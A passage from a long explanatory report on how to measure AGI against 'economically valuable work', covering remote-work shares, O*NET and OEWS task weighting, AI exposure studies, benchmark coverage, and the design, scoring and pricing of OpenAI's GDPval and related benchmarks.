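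Definitions based on a drop-in remote worker are easier to meet than the Charter's, and data on working from home give a rough idea of how much easier. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET surveys of nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or operating vehicles being very important to the job. Based on official employment and pay figures, the remaining occupations made up about 37% of US jobs and, assuming the same hours in every occupation, 46% of wages. An AI system that did all of those jobs perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore cover less than half of US work, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

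Dingel and Neiman describe 37% as an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that clearly can't be done from home. They class 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying those teachers would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. Their method even classes childcare workers as able to work from home.

But a job that nobody can do entirely from home may still contain remote tasks, so later studies counted tasks. *Work That Can Be Done from Home* (Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues, 2020) asked workers what share of their tasks they could do from home. Occupation and industry explained only about a quarter of the variation in the answers, so a single label for a whole occupation hides much of that variation. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label whether each task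 in O*NET can be done remotely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records how much people actually work from home.

| Source | What it counts | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages paid for those jobs | 46% |
| Adams-Prassl and colleagues | Tasks that workers say they could do from home | 43% |
| Epoch AI | O*NET tasks that people could do remotely | 34% |
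| Epoch AI | Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Hours that people worked from home in 2025 | 15.5% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | People who worked from home for all their hours in 2025 | 10.5% |

These national figures are all below half, but some local ones are above it. In the San Francisco area, 45% of jobs, accounting for 58% of wages, can be done from home by Dingel and Neiman's method. A perfect remote worker would therefore fail if work is measured by jobs but pass if it is measured by wages, like the office system in the invented economy. In the San Jose area, the shares are 51% and 66%, so it would pass on both measures.

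The boundary of remote work can also move. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, examined nearly 600 million job advertisements in five countries. In the occupations that Dingel and Neiman class as suitable for home working, an average of 16% of US advertisements in 2025 offered at least one remote day a week. In the unsuitable occupations the average was 4%, but one of them had a share of 38%. Employers in the same industry hiring for the same occupations also differed widely in how often they offered remote work. Hansen and colleagues conclude that remote work depends on how employers design jobs as well as on technology. If employers redesigned enough jobs around AI systems, an AI remote worker might cover more than half of all work without becoming more capable.

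Such a system would still be important even if it missed the threshold. Epoch AI modelled an economy in which AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. In the model, output doubled under pessimistic assumptions about how well remote work can substitute for other work, and grew more than tenfold under the assumptions the model's author considers more likely.

### A fully specified version

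Here is one way to fill in the Charter's definition:

> An AGI is a single system that can learn a new job and can outperform the median worker at tasks that account for more than half of the 2025 US wage bill, including at least a quarter of the wage bill in every major occupational group.

The last two rows of the table add conditions that the Charter does not contain.

| Term | Choice |
|---|---|
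| "Most" | M is greater than 0.5, with each task weighted by its share of the wage bill |
| "Economically valuable work" | All tasks, physical ones included, that US wage and salary workers did in 2025, at 2025 pay; profit is irrelevant |
| "Outperform" | Blind graders prefer the system's result in more than half of comparisons, with ties counting against it; the system also costs no more and takes no longer |
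| "Humans" | The median worker in the occupation, without generative AI |
| "Highly autonomous" | The system gets the instructions and review that an employee would get; any further human time counts towards its cost and speed |
| "Systems" | One system, which may use software tools but not human helpers, and which the developer may not alter between tasks |
| Capability or use | The system must show that it can do the work; no employer has to adopt it, and testers ignore legal barriers |
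| Breadth | The system outperforms workers at tasks worth at least 25% of the wage bill in each of the 22 major groups in US occupational statistics |
| Learning | The system reaches the standard of a competent new employee in a job invented for the test, after the same training |

The 50% and 25% thresholds are conventions, and anyone who prefers 90% can use it in the same rows. Under this version, the office system fails the breadth requirement even though it covers 60% of wages. A perfect remote worker fails both the wage and breadth requirements, because it covers only 46% of wages and, by Dingel and Neiman's classification, no jobs in construction, cleaning or food preparation.

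## How occupational databases are turned into task weights

No statistical agency publishes each task's share of the US wage bill, so researchers build these weights from two official sources. O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation, and OEWS gives the number of workers in each occupation and their pay.

### What O*NET contains

O*NET divides American work into 1,016 occupations and describes most of them with a list of tasks. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A typical entry for massage therapists is "Maintain treatment records."

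Many occupations have similar tasks with different wording, so O*NET also links tasks to broader work activities. O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) describes a hierarchy that runs from general activities, such as "Getting Information", through 332 intermediate activities to 2,087 detailed ones. The massage therapists' record-keeping falls under the detailed activity "Maintain medical records".

O*NET's *Task Ratings* file rates tasks in 911 occupations on three scales. Importance is an average score from 1 to 5. Relevance is the percentage of workers who say the task is part of their job. Frequency has seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance at least 3, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

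Most of these ratings come from people who do the job. The Department of Labor draws a random sample of workplaces and asks workers there to fill in questionnaires, covering about 200 occupations a year. For some occupations, experts supply the ratings instead. The samples can be small. For example, 61 shuttle drivers reported how often they do one task. An estimated 83% of shuttle drivers do it daily, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 96%.

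O*NET publishes an update every quarter, but most updates don't change the task ratings. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the February 2026 release changed 886 occupations, but only in job titles, career interests and required preparation. The August release updated task ratings for 205 occupations. At about 200 occupations a year, updating every occupation's ratings takes between four and five years.

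### From wage bill to task weight

Occupation codes connect O*NET to OEWS. Massage therapists, for example, are 31-9011.00 in O*NET and 31-9011 in OEWS. OEWS is less detailed, with only about 830 categories, so several O*NET occupations can fall under one OEWS category and share its pay figure. A researcher who assigns the category's full number of workers to each of those occupations will count the same people more than once.

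The calculation starts with each occupation's wage bill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 with average annual pay of $69,770, or a national wage bill of about $10.85 trillion. The 3.4 million registered nurses earn $101,420 on average, or $343 billion in total, so nursing has a weight of 3.2%. The 3.9 million fast food and counter workers earn $32,150 on average, so their work has a weight of 1.2%.

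The next step divides each occupation's weight among its tasks:

$$w_k = \frac{N_o \, y_o}{\sum_j N_j \, y_j} \times \frac{r_k}{\sum_{m \in o} r_m}$$

Here k is a task in occupation o, N is the number of workers and y is their average pay. The left-hand fraction is the occupation's share of the national wage bill. The right-hand fraction is the task's share of the occupation, based on a rating r such as importance. The weights of all tasks in all occupations sum to one. To find the weight of an activity that many occupations share, such as keeping medical records, a researcher adds up the weights of the tasks linked to it. (A task linked to several activities has to be split among them, or the total will exceed one.)

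For example, O*NET lists massage therapists' median pay in 2025 as $58,450 and their number in 2024 as 168,000, so their wage bill is about $9.8 billion, or 0.09% of the national total. The *Massage Therapists* page lists 14 tasks, with importance converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores add up to 1,039, so a task with a score of 91 gets 91/1,039 of the wage bill.

| Task | Importance | Share of pay | Pay assigned |
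|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss medical history and pain with clients | 95 | 9.1% | $898 million |
| Massage and knead muscles | 91 | 8.8% | $860 million |
| Restock supplies and sanitise equipment | 88 | 8.5% | $832 million |
| Maintain treatment records | 81 | 7.8% | $766 million |
| Use aids such as infrared lamps and ice | 43 | 4.1% | $406 million |
| Nine other tasks | 641 | 61.7% | $6,058 million |
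| Total | 1,039 | 100% | $9,820 million |

The $9.8 billion wage bill for massage therapists is a rough estimate. It uses median pay instead of the mean, and its employment figure comes from the Bureau's projections, which include self-employed people, while OEWS does not. It is also too high because the annual wage assumes 2,080 hours of work a year, but 77% of massage therapists told O*NET that they usually work less than 40 hours a week. The same problem affects the whole calculation, because OEWS counts each part-time employee as one worker, and multiplying by full-year pay treats them as full-time.

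The division among tasks is a bigger problem. Under this method, restocking and sanitising is worth almost as much as massage because therapists rate both tasks as very important. A clinic needs clean equipment to operate, but it doesn't necessarily pay nearly as much for cleaning as for massage.

### Nobody observes a wage per task

An employer pays a massage therapist for an hour of work, and no payroll record or survey splits that pay between massaging and cleaning, so any division is an assumption. Suppose a therapist earns $28.10 an hour and spends six hours of the day massaging and two cleaning. If every hour is worth the same, cleaning accounts for a quarter of the day's pay. If the clinic could hire a cleaner for $15 an hour, one could argue that cleaning is worth only $30 of the day's $224.80, or 13%.

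Researchers have used many different rules to weight tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier methods. Nine rely at least partly on importance, frequency, or the distinction between core and supplemental tasks, and one asks a language model for the weights. *Working with AI* multiplies a task's relevance by 2 to the power of its importance, so each extra point of importance doubles the task's weight.

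Since employers mostly pay for time, the share of working time is easier to defend than importance. But O*NET records only how often people do a task, not how long it takes. Answering the phone ten times a day may take less time than writing one report. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the missing durations in three steps:

1. They convert O*NET's frequency categories into the average number of times a day that workers do each task.
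2. They ask a language model, GPT-5.2, which task in each pair takes longer to do once, and combine the answers into a ranking.
3. They find durations that fit the ranking as far as possible and make each occupation's tasks add up to seven hours a day. Among the solutions, they choose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

The method gives time shares for 876 occupations, but for 64% of them the ranking conflicted with the seven-hour limit, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped part of the ranking. They checked the results with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers. The estimated durations agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did. This agreement is encouraging, but all five are office occupations, and the workers ranked tasks without timing them.

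Even perfect data on how workers divide their time among tasks would not give a wage for each task, because weighting tasks by time assigns the same value to an hour of cleaning as to an hour of massage.

### Exposure studies

Most AI research that uses O*NET tasks is about exposure, meaning whether AI could help with a task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an early example in which crowd workers judged 2,069 detailed work activities on 23 factors, such as how routine the work was and how much data was available.

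The best-known exposure study is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They call a task exposed if access to a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Raters put each task in one of three main classes. E0 means no exposure, E1 means that the model alone would be enough, and E2 means that the worker would also need software built on top of the model. (A further class, E3, covers tasks that depend on processing images.)

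Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters did not represent the range of occupations they judged. The study estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Language models alone would speed up about 15% of tasks, but the share rose to between 47% and 56% with additional software, which raters had to imagine.

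Weighting by wages produces a higher estimate of exposure than weighting by number of jobs, because better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. Given earlier factory automation, many people would expect the opposite.

The weight given to an E2 task is also a matter of choice. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), the study's widely used beta score counts an E2 task half as much as an E1 task. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which uses a similar rubric, states that the weight on tasks needing extra software or vision "is not an empirical quantity".

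The choice of task weights can matter just as much. Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5. With these weights, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that 44% of massage therapists' work is exposed, including treatment plans, records and referrals. But they estimate that these exposed tasks take up only 16% of therapists' time. Applied to the wage bill above, the two shares come to $4.3 billion and $1.6 billion. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because the few exposed tasks include the long calculations that take up most of their day. Switching to time weights removed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations from the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs.

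Importance ratings are usually so close together that weighting tasks by them is almost the same as weighting tasks equally. For massage therapists, the highest rating is only about twice the lowest, while the time spent on different tasks can vary far more. Occupation scores weighted by importance are therefore very similar to unweighted scores in two other studies, with a correlation of 0.9995 in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* and 0.986 in a similar comparison in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. These correlations don't show that weights hardly matter in general, or that either rule matches how people spend their time.

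The raters predicted from a task description whether AI would save time. Nobody gave the task to a system and marked the result, so exposure also doesn't measure performance. A worker who finishes a report in half the time with AI may still have to correct the system's mistakes, and the system might fail every attempt on its own. The success rate pᵢ in the weighted score S must come from actual attempts. Using exposure scores instead would count help with a task as success at it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that employers may not be using AI for an exposed task.

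### What AI benchmarks cover

Benchmarks measure performance, but only on tasks their developers choose. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. The benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in settings such as a web browser or desktop.

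Wang and colleagues used O*NET to build two classifications, one of work domains and one of skills. The first contains all 1,016 occupations, and the second is based on work activities. They sampled 10,288 benchmark tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to every domain and skill it involved. They took employment and pay from official statistics and used another language model to label each O*NET task as digital or physical.

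The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mostly programming. Wang and colleagues calculate that this field accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other highly digital fields got little attention.

| Domain | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

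The gap for management is especially large when work is weighted by pay. In the May 2025 OEWS figures, management occupations have 7% of jobs and 15% of wages, and that wage share is about ten times their share of benchmark examples. An unweighted average over these benchmarks would therefore depend heavily on performance in programming and almost not at all on performance in management, the best-paid large group of occupations.

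The benchmarks have a similar imbalance in skills. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, and contain little interaction with other people. These estimates rely on O*NET's importance scores, so they involve the same kind of assumption as dividing a wage among tasks. The imbalance probably exists because it is easier to write clear instructions for a programming task and check the answer automatically than to do so for managing a team.

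Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. A category counts as covered if even one example matches it, so the benchmarks may test some covered categories only lightly. GDPval's designers selected occupations partly by their wages. With only 220 tasks, it had the broadest skill coverage of any single benchmark and tied for the broadest domain coverage.

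All these results depend on GPT-5's matching, which Wang and colleagues checked in two ways. First, two people classified 90 randomly chosen examples, and agreement between them and the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. Then three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Many of the disagreements were about ambiguous tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. The model also found no valid domain for about 9% of the examples. Errors on this scale could shift the percentages, but they would have to fall mostly on management tasks to explain why management is so rare.

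To save money, Wang and colleagues sampled only about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks. ColBench, a software benchmark, has 20,020 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, but contributed only 860 to the sample. Their percentages therefore describe a sample that limits the influence of the largest benchmarks. Their findings on physical work are tentative because only two of the 43 benchmarks cover it.

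Wang and colleagues also examined how complex a task agents could complete without help, measuring complexity by the number of steps. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps. Even in software, where agents did best, success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose. A high score on an occupation's short tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system can do its longer tasks.

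They advise benchmark designers to cover more domains and skills, use realistic tasks, and score intermediate steps as well as the final result. Reweighting existing results by wages would help only for the kinds of work a benchmark already tests. If it has no legal tasks, no weighting can show how well a system does legal work.

### Faults in the database, and which ones can be repaired

Some task lists are out of date. O*NET keeps a separate file of emerging tasks, with 328 entries in May 2026, but these are proposals for future surveys and have no ratings yet. Some of its links between tasks and work activities date from 2014. More frequent surveys would fix this, and O*NET has begun to use AI to speed up the work. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that AI and subject experts identified new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. The estimates of time shares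 are also cheap to update, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid only $250 for the model's rankings for all 876 occupations.

O*NET divides some work more finely than other work, which affects importance weights as well as plain task counts. For massage therapists, it lists massaging and kneading muscles separately from applying finger and hand pressure, and the two tasks together get 17% of the pay. If O*NET combined them into one task with a score of 91, that task would get less than 10%. Accurate time shares would solve this, because the combined task would take as long as the two separate ones.

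Household surveys can also fill at least some of the gaps in the pay data. OEWS leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture, and its pay figures exclude overtime. The surveys can supply information on self-employed people and on actual working hours, which would correct the overcounting of part-time workers. Unpaid work is harder to include because it has no wage.

Both databases cover only the United States. Other countries have different jobs and pay, so researchers there can build their own task lists. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) takes tasks from British civil service job advertisements. It assumes that employers list duties roughly in order of importance, and gives each duty three-quarters of the weight of the one before. For one vacancy, the estimated exposure was 0.444 under this rule, 0.433 with equal weights and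 0.493 when each duty got half the weight of the one before. The method works without O*NET, but it still requires an assumption about how pay divides among tasks.

Better surveys would help less with the assumption that tasks are separable. O*NET rates each task on its own and does not record which tasks depend on one another. A massage therapist may change the treatment plan after feeling a tense muscle, so a system that writes plans without touching the client is not doing quite the same task. O*NET does list some coordination, such as consulting other health professionals, but not fitting all the tasks together and deciding which to do next. Researchers could ask workers which tasks depend on which, but a weighted sum would still count each task separately.

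Tacit knowledge, what people know how to do but can't fully explain, is the hardest omission to repair. An experienced massage therapist can feel how much pressure a client's shoulder will take, but the task statement "Massage and knead muscles" describes a beginner's work just as well. More task statements wouldn't capture the difference. A test would have to give the system real clients and judge the results.

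## GDPval: tasks chosen and priced by wages

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that turns the Charter's "economically valuable work" into a set of tests. OpenAI used O*NET and OEWS to choose which work to test AI systems on. The benchmark is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan, the first author of the benchmark's paper, calls such real-world measurement "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI".

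### How wages choose the occupations

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Its designers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, then ranked each sector's occupations by total wages paid. They selected the top five in each sector that passed a test for digital work, except in retail trade, which supplied only four.

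*GDPval* explains both limits by the budget for collecting tasks. They have some odd effects. General and operations managers work in every industry, but their whole $477 billion wage bill counts as retail. Concierges qualified with a wage bill of $1.8 billion because they had little digital competition in real estate. In professional services the fifth place went to project management specialists, with $109 billion, so a digital occupation there with a wage bill of $100 billion would have missed out. (The analyst firm SemiAnalysis objects to selecting work by GDP at all.)

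To pass the digital test, an occupation needed a digital share D of at least 60%:

$$D_o = \frac{\sum_{k \in o} a_k \, d_k}{\sum_{k \in o} a_k}, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{f_k}{7} + \frac{m_k}{5} + \frac{v_k}{100}\right)$$

Here k is a task in occupation o. GPT-4o classified each task, and d is 1 for tasks it labeled "digital/knowledge work" and 0 for those it labeled "manual/physical". The score a is the average of O*NET's ratings for frequency (f), importance (m) and relevance (v), each divided by the maximum of its scale. An hourly task therefore gets 1 for frequency and a yearly task gets 1/7, although a full-time worker does the hourly task about two thousand times as often.

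Counter and rental clerks only narrowly passed the test. GPT-4o classed 10 of their 16 tasks as digital, a share of 62.5% unweighted and 63.9% weighted, so the ratings make little difference, as with the importance weights for massage therapists. Each digital task has a weight of at least 5.67%, so relabeling any one of them as manual would have removed the occupation from the benchmark. The labels are debatable. Advising customers on the care of merchandise counts as digital, while greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent counts as manual.

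"Digital" here means "not manual", so registered nurses have a share of 81% and police supervisors 76%. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the US wage bill. That total includes pay for the hours that nurses spend on physical care, which GDPval does not test.

### Writing and grading the tasks

For each occupation, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and an average of 14 years. It accepted fewer than a tenth of the applicants. The professionals wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. OpenAI has published five per occupation, or 220 in total.

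A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. In one task, an audio technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band of five. The plan must show every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request lists which musicians use in-ear monitors and who wants to hear whom. At least three reviewers, and five on average, checked each task for realism and clarity.

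GDPval's task writers matched their tasks to O*NET statements to cover a broad range of each job. But the public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for these occupations, or 14%.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and unlabelled work from people and AI models, then ranked the work. A model's work could win, tie or lose against the professional's, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. *GDPval* notes that the blinding was imperfect, since some models have a recognisable style and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself.

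Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half agreement. Graders who tossed a coin between win and loss would agree 50% of the time, so personal taste could have affected many of the verdicts. When OpenAI asked more experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

### What a task is worth

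GDPval estimates each task's value by multiplying the hours a professional needs by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The average over the full set is $391, well above the median of $147, because a few tasks are extremely long (the longest takes 605 hours).

GDPval estimates task values from wages, whereas another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, uses what clients paid. GDPval's method values every hour in an occupation equally, and it assigns a task a higher value if the person estimating the time works slowly. The paper acknowledges that the median wage probably understates what professionals this experienced would charge.

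The hours are uncertain as well. For the same 220 public tasks, the paper's summary statistics give averages of 9.49 hours and $398, while its cost analysis uses 6.7 hours (404 minutes) and $361. The paper does not explain the difference. *Joules-to-GDP*, the October 2026 paper on economic value per unit of energy, uses a separate set of expert times for these tasks, with a median of 2.34 hours compared with 5 hours in GDPval's statistics. Using the shorter times would roughly halve the value of a typical task.

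### The win rate is not weighted by wages

Wages determine which occupations are in GDPval and what each task is worth, but the headline result does not appear to be weighted by wages. This result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work as better than the professional's or, in the version usually quoted, at least as good. Each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The paper mentions no weights, so all the tasks seem to count equally.

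Five concierge tasks therefore count as much as five tasks for general and operations managers, even though those managers together earn 265 times as much as concierges do. *Joules-to-GDP* replaces equal weights with weights based on sectors' shares of GDP. The table compares equal weights, these GDP-based weights, and weights calculated from the wage bills that GDPval reports.

| Sector | Equal weight per task | Wage-bill weight | GDP weight |
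|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 11.4% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Government | 11.4% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| Manufacturing | 11.4% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Professional services | 11.4% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Health care | 11.4% | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| Finance | 11.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Retail trade | 9.1% | 19.5% | 8.3% |
| Wholesale trade | 11.4% | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| Information | 11.4% | 1.2% | 7.1% |

Switching to wage weights could change a score a lot. The seven occupations with the largest wage bills account for 53% of total wages but only 16% of the tasks. A system that always won in those seven and always lost in the other 37 would have a win rate of 16% and a wage-weighted score of 53%.

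For at least one model, though, the choice of weights makes almost no difference. *Joules-to-GDP* reports how often GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, won or tied in each occupation. Its average is 58.2% with equal weights, 58.2% with wage-bill weights and 58.0% with GDP weights. This is partly luck, because GLM 5.2 won or tied on 80% of the tasks for general and operations managers, who earn 16% of the wages, but on only 20% of the tasks for registered nurses, who earn 11%. If those two results were swapped, the equal-weight score would stay the same but the wage-weighted score would drop to 55.1%.

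Wage weights also make a small benchmark noisier. With five tasks per occupation, changing the verdict on one general manager task would move the wage-weighted score by 3.2 percentage points, while changing it on one concierge task would move the score by about a hundredth of a point. Under equal weights, either change would move the score by just under half a point. A wage-weighted GDPval would need many more tasks in the biggest occupations.

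Another option is to weight each task by its own imputed value. This would probably have lowered the 2025 scores, because models did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

### How much time the model saves

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that leading models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. It adds that this counts only the model's running time and fees, not human oversight. The paper's own formula includes that oversight. It assumes that a professional asks the model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the work isn't good enough:

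$$T = t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{review}} + (1 - q)\, t_{\text{expert}}$$

T is the expected time per task and q is the model's win rate. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes on average, and a review takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate is 39%.

$$T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of about 1.12. By the same calculation for costs, with $361 for the expert and $86 for the review, the work is 1.18 times cheaper.

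The time people spend reviewing the model's work limits how much time it can save. The model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. Even a model that never lost would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking it. Under a definition of AGI that counts human time against the system, cheaper or faster models would barely help unless people could also check the work more quickly or trust it unchecked.

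The estimate depends on some questionable inputs. The paper defines q as how often the model's work is better than the human's, but the 39% seems to include ties, since CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 won or tied on 38.8% of tasks. Including ties is reasonable, because work as good as a professional's is good enough to use. With the longer average of 9.49 hours per task, the speed-up would be 1.24.

The formula also understates the model's usefulness because it treats every loss as useless. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work again, they most often judged it acceptable but not as good as the professional's, and they rated it bad or worse only about 29% of the time. If professionals redid only that 29%, they would work about 2.2 times as fast. However, about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the formula leaves out the harm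 such mistakes would cause.

### Results in 2025 and since

The first round of grading compared the work of seven models with that of the professionals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, and graders especially liked its formatting and slide layouts. GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, together with a few technical changes, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

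OpenAI also tested how much the models relied on detailed requests. It cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the main results. It still matters for defining general AI by economically valuable work, because graders considered 89% of the normal requests well specified, and managers rarely give instructions that thorough.

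By spring 2026, several models were above 50% and the best was at about 74%, again counting ties. With the same times as before, a 74% win rate gives a speed-up of only about 1.8, because the review time does not change.

Many recent comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It uses GDPval's 220 public tasks, but its scores mean something different.

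| | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A professional's work | Another model's work |
| Grader | Human professionals | AI models |
| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Score | Win rate | Elo rating |

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, rank competitors by their results against each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means Claude Opus 5.5 should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time.

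None of these ratings shows whether a model does better work than a person. If every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same, even if the models had all overtaken the professionals. GDPval-AA is useful for choosing between models, but it cannot show that a model has met the Charter's definition.

A newer model can also score lower than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of GDPval-AA, but about 90 points above it on Artificial Analysis' benchmark of multi-week office projects. GPT-6 Astra may have scored lower on GDPval-AA because it did less work, taking about 24 steps per task compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, GDPval-AA is no longer part of the company's main index.

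### Adding up the dollars

*Joules-to-GDP* goes further than a win rate and uses the imputed values to estimate how much a model's work is worth. A model earns the full value of a task if its work wins or ties against the professional's, and nothing if it loses. An AI judge decides, and in a check it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. The paper then subtracts the cost of running the model and divides the total by the energy used. (A joule is a unit of energy.)

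To average over occupations, the paper gives each one this weight:

$$w_o = \gamma_s \, \frac{L_o}{\sum_{j \in s} L_j}$$

Here γ is sector s's share of GDP among the nine sectors, and L is the number of people in an occupation. The paper leaves wages out of the weights because each task's value already includes them. With wage-bill weights, lawyers' higher pay would count twice, in the price of an hour's work and in the weight of their occupation.

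By this method, GLM 5.2 produces work worth $74.19 per task and costs $1.92 to run, for a net value of $72.27. This excludes the cost of checking the work. GDPval put the average cost of a review at $86, more than the work is worth, although the two averages use different weights and expert times. Using mean wages instead of medians raises the value of the work to $85.57.

Prices also change which kinds of work look like AI's strengths. GLM 5.2 won or tied on 96% of tasks for concierges and recreation workers, its best result for any group of occupations, for a net value of $54 per task. It won or tied on 69% of engineering tasks, but the net value was $205 per task because the tasks take longer and engineers earn more.

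A further experiment in *Joules-to-GDP* compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI, which gives an idea of how much harder the Charter's standard becomes if its "humans" use AI. These experts took about 23% less time than unaided experts, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. Its net value per joule fell by 70%.

The same project has released GDPWorks, a set of 83 more tasks that adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks take longer than the GDPval tasks, with a median of 4 hours compared with 2.34, and typically come with six reference files instead of one. The published results do not use them yet. Their dollar values would still come from estimated hours and typical wages.

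## Benchmarks priced by what clients paid

GDPval estimates the dollar value of its tasks from hours and typical wages, not from prices that anyone paid. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, a client and a freelancer agree on a price for each job. Some benchmarks give AI systems old jobs from these platforms and use the original prices to calculate what each system would have earned.

### What a paid price reflects

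The price paid for a job shows that the client thought it was worth at least that much and that the freelancer was willing to accept that amount. It can reflect a tight deadline, a rare skill or the risk that the work will fail. An imputed value does not include these factors, so an emergency repair on a Sunday night is assigned the same value as a routine repair that takes as long.

Prices also depend on bargaining. Suppose a client would pay up to $1,000 for a short animation. An animator with a long list of good reviews might get $900. A newcomer who needs a first review, or an experienced animator in a country where $200 buys much more, might accept $200 for an equally good video. If prices set the weights, the $900 video counts four and a half times as much as each of the others, though all three would be equally hard for a machine to make. Their imputed values would be the same if the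 videos took equally long to make.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that covered 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% worse at predicting whom clients hired in the fields most exposed to language models. The posted hourly rate became a better predictor.

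### SWE-Lancer

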